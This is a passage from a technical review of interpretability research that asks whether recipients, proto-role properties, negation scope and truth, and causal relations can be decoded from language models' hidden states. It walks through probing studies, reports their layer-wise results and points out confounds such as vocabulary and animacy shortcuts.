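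The two readings of the name differ most in these layers, but the recipient role may be easiest to decode in others. The networks were nonlinear and were trained without role labels. The name also always follows "to" in one construction and never in the other. Place names often follow "to" in English, so the models may have relied on this one word rather than the kind of event. Sentences such as "I spoke to Jordan", where a person's name follows "to", would help separate the two explanations.

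### How far apart the two constructions lie

Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, compared whole sentences in Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer decoder, using 5,000 pairs of double-object and prepositional sentences with 200 verbs. People had already rated which version of each pair they preferred. "Give", for example, suits the double-object construction well, while "donate" suits it poorly. Rakshit and Goldberg sorted the sentences into five tiers, from those that strongly suited one construction to those that suited both equally.

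At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, reduced the result to 150 dimensions and rescaled it to a length of 1. They then calculated the energy distance E between the double-object sentences x and the prepositional sentences y:

E² = 2 · avg|x − y| − avg|x − x′| − avg|y − y′|

The first average covers all pairs of sentences from different constructions, and the other two cover pairs from the same construction. The result is zero only if the two sets of vectors have the same distribution.

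Energy distance dipped slightly in the middle layers and then rose sharply. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each construction falls into each of 1,000 regions of the space, rose steeply in the early layers and stayed high. In the tier with the strongest preferences, it reached about 0.6, close to its maximum of 0.69. Rakshit and Goldberg don't try to reconcile the two curves. One possible explanation is that the two sets of sentences move closer together in the middle layers without overlapping, which would lower the energy distance but leave them in different regions.

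On both measures, the constructions were further apart when the sentences suited them better. Rakshit and Goldberg found the same pattern in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and conclude that the models' representations of constructions are graded and depend on meaning. But vocabulary may explain much of the pattern. The top tier compares double-object sentences such as "Maria asked him some questions" with prepositional sentences whose verbs favour the prepositional construction, while the verbs in the bottom tier suit both constructions. An input-embedding baseline would help check this.

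The study also provides little evidence about recipients, because these measures capture how the two constructions differ, and a probe that finds the recipient in both must rely on something they share.

### Recipients or just living beings?

Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022), in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, came closer to isolating recipients, although they tested the models' predictions rather than their hidden states. They added two invented nouns to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). In training sentences such as "I gave the ricket a box" and "I gave the teacher a thax", "ricket" was always the recipient and "thax" the thing given. Each model was trained on active sentences with "gave" in just one of the two constructions, and only the embeddings of the two new words could change.

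Petty and colleagues then masked the nouns in new sentences and checked which of the invented words the model gave a higher probability in each gap. With "gave", BERT was right at least 95% of the time in both constructions, active and passive, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is demanding because the subject is the recipient in "A ricket was given the thax" but the thing given in "The thax was given to a ricket".

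The models were less accurate on other verbs. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on "gave". Each range covers both constructions, both voices and both versions of the training.

| Verb in the test | Thing given ("thax") | Recipient ("ricket") |
|---|---|---|
| taught | 90% to 100% | 99% to 100% |
| sent | 71% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
| told | 15% to 98% | 93% to 100% |

Scores were lowest on prepositional sentences with "told", a combination that Petty and colleagues almost never found in a sample of newspaper text. RoBERTa preferred "ricket" in both gaps of most of these sentences, so its high recipient score there doesn't show that it identified the recipients.

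A separate test on newspaper sentences suggests a reason. In every construction, BERT predicted living beings as recipients and things as what they received. The models may therefore have learned only that a ricket is alive and a thax is not. They would still need information about which positions take a living being, but they could have learned this separately for each construction, without a general representation of a recipient. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with this explanation.

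### Roles as bundles of properties

A recipient, like an agent, is usually aware of what is happening, but it need not cause anything. In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed a theory that allows for such mixtures by replacing the fixed list of roles with two clusters of properties, which he called proto-roles. The proto-agent acts by choice, is sentient, causes an event or a change in another participant, and moves. The proto-patient undergoes a change, is affected by another participant, and stays still relative to it. A participant can have any number of properties from either cluster, and the participant with the most proto-agent properties normally becomes the subject.

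Later researchers turned the theory into ratings by asking people how likely it was, for example, that a participant chose to be involved. The ratings for three verbs, averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, show why the label "agent" can be too coarse:

| Verb | Subject: acts by choice | Subject: is aware | Object: is aware | Object: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
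| kill | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| amaze | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2022), in *Does BERT Recognize an Agent?*, tested whether a linear mapping could predict fourteen such ratings from a verb's hidden state in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. The mapping compresses the hidden state into ten weighted sums, then predicts all the ratings from them.

They began with 155 verbs, averaging each verb's hidden states over all its occurrences. One way to score the mapping is to check, for each verb, whether it ranks the properties correctly. BERT's correlation with the human ratings was 0.71 to 0.74 on this measure, but random vectors reached 0.64, because most verbs have similar profiles. The other way is to check, for each property, whether the mapping ranks the verbs correctly. Random vectors scored −0.07 here, so this measure is more informative:

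| Layers of BERT | Correlation by property |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.31 |
| 5–8 | 0.36 |
| 9–12 | 0.34 |
| 13–16 | 0.39 |
| 17–20 | 0.36 |
| 21–24 | 0.34 |

The highest value is at 54% to 67% depth, but Proietti and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. BERT's score was also not much higher than those of older word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The best of these scored 0.31 in Lebani and Lenci's earlier study, *Investigating Dowty's proto-roles with embeddings*. Much of what the mapping found may therefore be part of the verb's general meaning, which is a reason to expect results to vary little with depth.

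Proietti and colleagues then used individual occurrences of verbs, which preserve the context. At layer 16, the correlation by property was 0.43 for subjects and 0.38 for objects. They later compared BERT with three other models in *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models*:

| Model | Type | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | encoder | 0.43 | 0.38 |
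| DistilBERT | encoder | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| GPT2-XL | decoder | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | decoder | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The decoders did almost as well as the encoders on subjects but much worse on objects. Left-to-right attention explains this, because English objects usually follow the verb. Size made less difference. GPT2-XL has about 21 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M but scored only 0.01 higher on subjects and 0.05 higher on objects.

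### When the subject is not the agent

The subject of a verb such as "break" can fill either proto-role. Tony is the agent in "Tony broke the window", but in "The window broke" the subject is the thing that changes. Proietti and colleagues trained their mapping on the subjects of verbs with an object, then applied it to 50 pairs of sentences like these. For BERT, in 35 of the pairs, the mapping predicted more agent-like properties for the subject of the sentence with an object, as expected.

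In most such pairs, though, one subject is a person and the other a thing, so the mapping could have succeeded by detecting only whether the subject was animate. Other researchers have shown that animacy can be read from BERT's hidden state at the verb. The failures also suggest this explanation, since in six of the fifteen, the subject of the sentence without an object was the more animate of the two.

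The decoders provide stronger evidence for this explanation. A decoder's hidden state at "broke" can't reflect whether an object follows. With GPT2-XL, the predicted awareness of the subject was still 0.21 higher in sentences with an object, compared with 0.24 with BERT. The subject and other earlier words are evidently enough to produce most of the effect. A better test would use the same subject in both sentences, as in "The nurse woke the patient" and "The nurse woke", and probe a token at the end.

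### Verb senses and sets of roles

A verb's roles also depend on its sense, since running a company involves different participants from running a mile. Conia and Navigli compared sense and role information in the 12-layer BERT. Their linear probe identified verb senses with 94.4% accuracy from the hidden layers and about 85% from either the input embeddings or an untrained model. To find out which layers mattered, they had the probe learn a weighted average of all the layers. The weights for senses were fairly even, slightly favoring the top layers, while for sets of roles the probe relied mostly on layers 6 to 10, at 50% to 83% depth. The difference was surprising because the dictionary behind the labels defines each set of roles for a particular sense.

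The pattern was similar but weaker in RoBERTa, and multilingual models used similar layers for English and Chinese. The pattern did not hold for nouns that describe events or participants, such as "writer", where senses and roles had similar layer weights. A probe trained on the roles of verbs scored only 63.3 F1 on nouns, less than the 68.5 of a probe trained on nouns in an untrained model, so it had evidently not found a general code for roles. The learned weights show which layers help in combination, not how well each layer does alone.

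The labels are the bigger problem for recipients. A set of roles lists which roles a sentence fills, but not who fills them, so it stays the same when the giver and recipient swap places. The labels are also numbered, and although ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 the patient, ARG2 is the recipient for "give" and something else for many other verbs. An average score over all labels therefore doesn't show how well the probe identifies recipients.

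Work on larger models has relied on prompting. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign numbered roles and proto-role properties. Of the participants it marked as causing the event, it labelled 90.5% as ARG0 and 2% as ARG2. These answers largely fit Dowty's theory, but they don't show whether a linear probe could find these properties in the model's hidden states.

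### What a balanced test of recipients would need

Even the probing studies that include acts of giving don't isolate the recipient. Denning and colleagues' sentences about milk mention only two people, so anything that identifies the giver also identifies the recipient. Zhang and McCoy's probes had labels only for subject, verb and object, and the proto-role studies covered subjects and direct objects.

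A balanced test would use both constructions and put living beings in both roles, as in these sentences:

| Sentence | Role of "nurse" |
|---|---|
| The agency sent the nurse the guard. | recipient |
| The agency sent the guard to the nurse. | recipient |
| The agency sent the nurse to the guard. | patient |
| The agency sent the guard the nurse. | patient |

As with position and voice, neither the construction nor the order of the two nouns predicts the nurse's role by itself, so a linear probe given only these two cues could not exceed 75% accuracy. The set would also need sentences with other uses of "to", and a probe on a decoder would have to use a later token, such as the full stop.

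To separate recipients from goals, the test would also need recipients that are not people. A bank is a recipient in "The firm sent the bank a cheque" but may be merely a destination in "The firm sent a van to the bank". The test sentences should also use verbs that did not occur in training, since RoBERTa's poor performance on "told" shows that success with one verb may not carry over to another. These verbs would need to allow both constructions, which rules out verbs like "donate".

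## Where does negation become decodable, and what exactly is decoded?

A probe can detect the word "not" in a language model's hidden states within the first few layers. This says little about whether the model has worked out what the "not" does to the sentence. Take "Paris, which is the capital of France, is not in Spain." A "polarity probe" trained on sentences like this one could be reading any of four things:

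| What the probe may read | In this sentence |
|---|---|
| Presence of the word | There is a "not". |
| Scope | The "not" applies to being in Spain, not to being the capital of France. |
| Truth of the whole statement | The statement is true. |
| Changed meaning of the negated phrase | "Not in Spain" means somewhere else. |

Polarity in the strict sense belongs to a particular clause, so it corresponds to the scope of negation. In single-clause sentences, which most studies of negation use, a probe that detects the negation word also gets the polarity right.

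### The word "not"

A probe on the token "not" can detect the word from its input embedding. A probe on a later token needs only one attention head to copy information from "not" to that token. A probe might detect "not" even in an untrained model, because attention with random weights still mixes a little of every earlier token into later ones.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured how many layers it takes for information about "not" to reach the phrase it negates. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight decoders with 32 layers each. Their prompts came in pairs such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". They took the hidden state at the last token of "amphibian", reduced it to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to tell the "not" prompts from the "indeed" prompts.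 No classifier could do this from the input embeddings, because "amphibian" has the same vector in both prompts. By layer 4 (13% depth), the classifier was almost always right on held-out prompts.

The classifier only had to distinguish "not" from "indeed". A hidden state that recorded nothing more than a nearby "not" would have been enough.

### Scope

In 2016, Ettinger and colleagues proposed a task that moves "not" from one clause to another. It would test negation scope directly, but nobody seems to have run it layer by layer on a current decoder.

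Ettinger and colleagues suspected that earlier models took a shortcut by attaching each "not" to the next verb, and the sentences would have to rule this out. "The guard did not, when the alarm rang, leave" rules it out because the next verb is "rang" but the "not" applies to "leave". Some sentences also have two readings. "The guard did not leave because the alarm rang" can mean that the alarm kept the guard there, or that the guard left for some other reason.

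For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of negated questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into existing questions. They then had a language model check whether the scope of the negation covered the whole original question. About 17% of the 126,756 negated questions failed, and 84% of the failures contained "never", which adds a meaning about time. Yoon and colleagues removed the failed questions, so their experiments don't test how models handle differences in scope.

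### Why truth probes fail on negated statements

The clearest results on negation come from probes for truth. Several groups trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) then explained this failure in *Truth is Universal*, and later work builds on their result.

They used simple statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each one by inserting "not". This also reverses its truth: "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, so its negation is true. They ran the statements through the chat version of Llama 3 8B and took the hidden state of the final token at layer 12 of 32 (38% depth). They chose this layer because the difference between true and false statements was largest there, relative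 to the variation within each group. They then approximated each hidden state **h** as

**h** ≈ **μ** + τ**g** + τp**s**

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector **g** is the general truth direction, which shifts all true statements the same way. The vector **s** is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, which shifts true affirmative statements one way and true negated statements the opposite way. The average **μ** is separate for each topic and polarity, so it accounts for the presence of "not". Bürger and colleagues chose **g** and **s** to minimize the approximation's squared error.

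For example, suppose a hidden state has only two entries, **μ** is zero, **g** = (1, 0), and **s** = (0, 1.5). The last two columns show the scores two different probes would give, where a positive score means "true".

| Statement | τ | p | Hidden state | Probe (1, 1.5) | Probe (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
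| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

In the affirmative statements, both entries change sign together, so a probe trained only on these uses both and points along (1, 1.5). It gives "Paris is not in Spain" a score of 1 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1.5) = −1.25, so it classifies this true statement as false. It also classifies the false statement "Paris is not in France" as true. A probe trained on all four statements can recover (1, 0), because only the sign of the first entry matches the truth of all four.

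The failure isn't inevitable. The affirmative probe points along **g** + **s**, and a true negated statement lies at **g** − **s**, so its score is

(**g** + **s**) · (**g** − **s**) = |**g**|² − |**s**|²

The probe gets negated statements wrong if **s** is longer than **g** and right if **s** is shorter. With **s** = (0, 0.5), for example, the score would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is correct. If the two are equally long, the probe can't separate true from false negated statements.

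Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics they had not used to estimate them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. The general direction separated true from false statements well, whether affirmative or negated, with an AUROC of 0.98 across all topics combined. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other open-weight models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

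### What the polarity-sensitive direction reads

The product τp gives the truth value of a statement after any "not" is removed. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both when Spain replaces France. A model that encoded only the association between Paris and France would produce the polarity-sensitive direction without taking the "not" into account.

The whole statement is true when this bare claim is true and the sentence affirms it, or when the claim is false and the sentence denies it. This is another exclusive-or, like the one of position and voice, so the general truth direction is good evidence that the network has combined "not" with the rest of the statement.

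Combining negation with the rest of a statement takes several layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a truth probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, the probes at layers 4 to 10 (13% to 31% depth) had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The probes in the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement.

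This is what the formula predicts. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states, while the general direction explained only about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained the larger share, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern found by Bürger and colleagues occurs at a transitional stage in the model's processing.

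They also say that probes in the early layers mainly capture polarity, but this doesn't quite fit their own results. A hidden state that recorded only polarity could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones, and the AUROC would be 0.5. An AUROC near 0 on negated statements means the probe can already decode which city belongs to which country, but the "not" has not yet changed the result.

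Together with the classifier that detected "not" by layer 4, this suggests that information about the word reaches other tokens well before it affects how the model represents the statement's truth. The comparison is loose because Zhou and colleagues probed the base version of the model at the negated phrase, while Poulis and colleagues probed the chat version at the full stop.

### Larger models or later layers?

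In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the outcome depends on how capable the model is. They trained truth probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The base and chat versions gave the same count except at 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
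| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

On statements about animals, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 when Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random ones, so the probes did not create the truth direction by themselves.

The link to capability is less certain. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they tested each model at only one layer, about 33% to 42% of the way through. At that depth in Llama 3.1 8B, the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong, so small differences between topics could determine whether a probe transfers. Llama 2 7B might pass the same test a few layers later. Separating the effect of model size from that of depth would require testing each model at every layer.

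All of these studies use facts that a model could have learned in training. They don't show whether a model represents what a text negates when the model couldn't have learned the relevant fact in training, as in a story in which a guard did not leave.

### Suppressing "frog" or promoting "dog"

A negated phrase should also change which words the model predicts next. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways this could happen after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model could suppress words that fit "amphibian", such as "frog", or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "dog".

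Judging by their answers alone, language models seem to handle negation poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts, comparing the probabilities of one correct and one incorrect answer. The models preferred the correct answer for 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, replacing "indeed" with "not" shifted the odds towards the answer that fits the negation, though often not enough to make the model prefer it.

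To find which layers process negation, Zhou and colleagues prevented the prompt's last token from attending to anything except itself and the first token, a few layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts when applied around layer 14 (44% depth), but increased it when applied around layer 17. They infer that attention around layer 14 brings in the effect of negation, and that later attention promotes words associated with the negated phrase, such as "frog" for "amphibian". Restricting attention from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

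They then examined the attention outputs at the last token in layers 10 to 18 using the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which words the vector makes more or less likely. It resembles a linear probe, except that the weights come from the model itself. When the prompt negated "gas" with "not", the attention outputs promoted "solid". Negating "in Asia" promoted "America", and negating "located near the ocean" promoted "inland".

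Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for words related to the negated meaning among the ten most promoted in each layer. It found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. For more than 30%, it found words related to the original phrase among the most suppressed. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original phrase, but rely more on construction.

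However, the two percentages are not directly comparable. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", and the judging model's instructions were lenient: "remaining" was listed as an example of acceptable evidence for "not biodegradable". With ten words from each of nine layers, some matches are likely by chance. Applying the same count to the affirmative prompts would show how many matches to expect by chance.

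### Avoiding one answer

Yoon and colleagues studied questions with a single correct answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and their negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They tested eight models, including the commercial GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. When it changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

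To investigate the cause, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open-weight models, mainly the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B. In cases where the model had successfully changed its answer, they replaced the information passing from one group of tokens to another with the information from the paired question, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two answers. An effect of 100% would mean that the preference moved all the way to the model's preference on the paired question.

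| Path | Layers with the largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" directly to the last token | – | 1.3% |

The effect of "not" therefore seems to reach the last token mostly through other words. It appears at "the capital of" about 20% of the way through the model's layers and at the last token about 50% of the way through. It shifts the last token's hidden state in a similar direction across questions. At layer 22, the shifts for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean.

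Subtracting the mean shift at layer 24 restored the original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. The same intervention had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only a small one in Qwen3.5-9B, an early sign that interventions on negation can be fragile. In Llama, the effect was largest at layer 13, close to layer 14, which Zhou and colleagues had identified in the base model.

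Yoon and colleagues found three changes after the shift reaches the last token. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer. For example, one head in layer 31 normally gave 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain", but only 9% in successfully negated questions. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which favours cities in general. Some neurons in the feed-forward networks promote particular cities, such as Paris.

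These neurons help an alternative become more likely than the original answer, mainly by suppressing the original. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on the 256 most important neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 on average, making it about 3,900 times less likely. The alternative became only about 3 times less likely.

The neurons also tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital, that answer is correct for Spain but wrong for France. Models did change their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common reply to negated questions.

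### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that the models suppress the affirmed content and promote something else. Zhou and colleagues consider construction, in which the promoted words reflect the meaning of the negated phrase, the more important process. Yoon and colleagues find that the promoted answer is often just the model's usual answer within the right category, which the model does not reliably adjust to what the question excludes.

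They also explain the failures differently. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model processes the negation correctly, but attention in later layers overrides it. Yoon and colleagues find that the correction itself is too weak. On questions where Gemma had repeated its answer, doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons reduced the repetition rate from 100% to 59%. The two explanations are compatible, since a weak correction is easier to override.

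Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. "Not an amphibian" leaves other classes of animals, such as mammals and birds, that a model can represent and promote, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with nothing else in common. The studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted how many prompts had relevant words among those promoted or suppressed, while Yoon and colleagues measured how much the probabilities of two specific answers changed.

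Neither experiment isolates a representation of the denial, because both require the model to produce a replacement. Promoting "solid" after "not gas" gives an acceptable answer, but liquids are not gases either, so "solid" does not mean the same as "not gas". "The guard did not leave" requires no replacement, and a model that follows the story has to retain the fact that the event did not happen.

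## Are causal relations decodable, or only the words that signal them?

Roles and polarity belong to single clauses, whereas a causal relation usually links two events. English texts convey such a relation in at least three ways, and each gives a probe a different shortcut:

| Where the cause is expressed | Example | What a probe could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| In the verb | Kim broke the window. | which verb it is |
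| In a connective | The pipe burst because the road sank. | the word "because" |
| Nowhere | The road sank. The pipe burst. | how plausible the pair is |

In the first example, "broke" means that Kim did something that caused the window to change. In the second, the connective, a word that links two clauses, states the relation. In the third, readers infer that the sinking road burst the pipe. The probes in *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?* (2023) use data in which annotators labelled such unmarked relations by supplying the missing connective.

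A probe may also detect that a text describes a cause without identifying which event is the cause. The word "because" is enough to detect that a cause is described, but not to identify it.

### Verbs that include a cause

Seyffarth, Samih and colleagues (2021) ran an early study of causative verbs, such as "break" with an object, in *Implicit representations of event properties within contextual language models*. They used VerbNet, a dictionary that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar, to find 2,157 verbs that are always causative in simple sentences with an object and 617 that never are. They also used alternating verbs such as "open", which is causative in "He opened the pack" but not in "The main console opens".

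They collected sentences with these verbs from the web and built three datasets, each with 40,000 training and 5,000 test sentences, half of them causative. Their models were the 12-layer BERT and XLNet and the 6-layer DistilBERT. A linear classifier read the hidden state of the special token that stands for the whole sentence. Seyffarth and colleagues had first fine-tuned the models to classify sentiment, so that this token would summarise the sentence, which means that the results don't describe the original models. With all layers combined, the classifier reached these accuracies:

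| Test sentences | BERT | DistilBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an object, 5 tokens | 95.2% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| With an object, 5 to 20 tokens | 89.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| With or without an object, including alternating verbs | 85.3% | 84.0% | 86.0% |

Classifiers trained on single layers were most accurate in the upper layers, with a slight drop at the last one. About 10% of the neurons were enough for nearly the same accuracy as the full set. When Seyffarth and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most useful of BERT's 9,984 neurons, accuracy fell by less than a point on the first two datasets and rose by 1.2 points on the third. In BERT and DistilBERT, most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers.

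In the first two datasets, however, no verb belongs to both classes and some test verbs also occurred in training, so a classifier could do very well by recognising the verbs alone. The chance accuracy on the input embeddings doesn't rule this out, because the special token has the same input embedding whatever the verb. The rise in accuracy over the layers may partly reflect information about the verb reaching that token. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorising words, so a control task would help here.

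The alternating verbs are a better test, and the results are much weaker:

| Use of the alternating verb | BERT | DistilBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative ("He opened the pack") | 89.7% | 84.4% | 94.9% |
| Not causative ("The main console opens") | 52.6% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| All test sentences with these verbs | 81.5% | 75.4% | 83.1% |

The bottom row is consistent with the other two rows only if about 78% of these sentences were causative. Always answering "causative" would then have scored about 78%, more than DistilBERT and only a few points less than the other two models. If both uses counted equally, BERT's accuracy would be 71%. That is better than chance, so its hidden states reflect more than the verb, but the extra information could just be whether the verb has an object.

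Seyffarth and colleagues point out that many of the apparent errors came from wrong labels, often because an automatic parser had parsed the sentence incorrectly. The test set also had few non-causative examples, with six for "open". The true accuracy may be higher, but the study doesn't show that BERT represents a causing event and a resulting one.

### Relations between clauses

Researchers have also probed discourse relations, which connect clauses or longer passages and include cause, contrast and condition. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) tested seven models at all twelve layers. In one task, the probe selected which of 15 connectives fits between two clauses. In another, it classified the relation between two passages as one of 18 types.

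The best depth varied by model. Averaged over these and five other discourse tasks, BERT did best in layers 7 to 10 (58% to 83% depth) and ELECTRA, a model of similar size, in its last three layers. BART, which has an encoder followed by a decoder, did best in the encoder (its first six layers). Koto and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe and gave no separate score for cause, so better results on contrasts or lists could raise a model's average.

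In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 open-weight decoders on far more data, about 224,000 relations in 13 languages, which they sorted into 17 types. Their probe was again a small neural network, but it read attention weights instead of hidden states. For each attention head, it received the highest weight within each of the two passages and the highest weight between them. The multilingual model Aya-23-35B had the best overall accuracy, about 58%.

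In that model, accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. A broad group of "causal-argumentative" relations scored lower than some other groups, but it also includes contrasts, evaluations and conditions, and scores varied widely within it. Contrasts and relations of purpose were among the easiest types to identify, while explanations were among the hardest. Eichin and colleagues present the result for cause itself only as a curve. The "cause" label also overlaps with "explanation", which covers reasons, so some confusion between the two may come from the labelling scheme.

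Neither study separates causal relations with a connective from those without one. The closest comparison comes from the Thai data, in which every relation has a connective. Thai was the only language on which a probe trained on that language alone clearly did better than one trained on all 13. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the connectives made the task easier, though the Thai collection is also large and contains only news.

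### "So" and "yet"

A more controlled experiment compares an expected consequence with an unexpected one. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct sentences with a gap and asked them to fill it with "able" or "unable". The right word depends on the connective, on whether the verb in the first clause is positive or negative, and on whether "not" precedes it:

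| Sentence | Missing word |
|---|---|
| John studied hard, so he was … to pass the exam. | able |
| John studied hard, yet he was … to pass the exam. | unable |
| She breaks rules, so she was … to join the team. | unable |
| She breaks rules, yet she was … to join the team. | able |
| She did not break rules, so she was … to join the team. | able |

If we write each cue as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of all three, which extends the exclusive-or of position and voice. With eight equally common kinds of sentence, a linear probe that has only the separate cues must get at least two kinds wrong, so its accuracy ceiling is again 75%. This is because fixing any one cue at either value leaves four kinds of sentence that form an exclusive-or, and the probe must get at least one of them wrong. There are six such groups of four, and each kind of sentence belongs to only three of them, so there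 must be at least two errors.

Bhattacharyya and Wein trained logistic regressions on the attention heads of the 32-layer Llama model to predict the missing word. At the connective, probes on two heads in layer 3 were already almost perfect, though most of the heads that gave accurate probes were in layers 8 to 16. At the last token, probes on several heads in layers 13 and 14 (41% to 44% depth) were close to perfect. If the test sentences were balanced over all three cues, the model must have combined the cues by those layers. The dataset had only 130 training examples and 30 test examples.

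Even perfect accuracy wouldn't mean that the probe had decoded a causal relation. "Able" is the right answer in both "so" and "yet" sentences, so the label records whether the outcome was good, not whether one event caused the other. Because the first clause always gives the circumstance and the second the outcome, the sentences can't be used to test whether the probe distinguishes cause from effect.

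### How plausibility could pass for cause

When a text has no connective, readers rely on what usually causes what. A probe trained on such text might therefore detect only whether an event is plausible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that language models encode plausibility in a form that a linear probe can read. They used sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a set of 70 items, each with one beginning and several endings. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow improbable, using fire impossible, and using yesterday inconceivable, because yesterday is not something anyone could use.

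For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took the hidden states at the full stop and averaged their differences:

**v** = average of (**h**₊ − **h**₋)

Here **h**₊ might come from the probable sentence and **h**₋ from the impossible one. To classify a new pair, they checked which of its two hidden states had the larger dot product with **v**. This is a linear probe whose weights come from an average instead of a fitting procedure. Its task is easier than that of most probes because it always compares two sentences.

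In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors sorted pairs from three other datasets at least as well as the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, and sometimes much better. They also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", so they must reflect word order as well as which words appear. Inconceivable events separated from the rest in the earliest layers. Probable and impossible events separated next, then probable and improbable ones, and finally improbable and impossible ones.

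The vector between probable and improbable events mostly tracked how likely people judged an event to be. The one between improbable and impossible events was also related to how easy a sentence was to imagine and how grammatical it was. The models may use causal knowledge to place events on these scales, but separating ice from fire doesn't show that a model represents fire as a cause of heat.

A probe could label the fall as the cause in "The vase broke because it fell" just because falls often break vases. This would usually work in ordinary text, but it would fail on "The vase fell because it broke", which presents the breakage as the cause. If every sentence also appeared with its two events swapped, a probe relying on this association would be 50% accurate.

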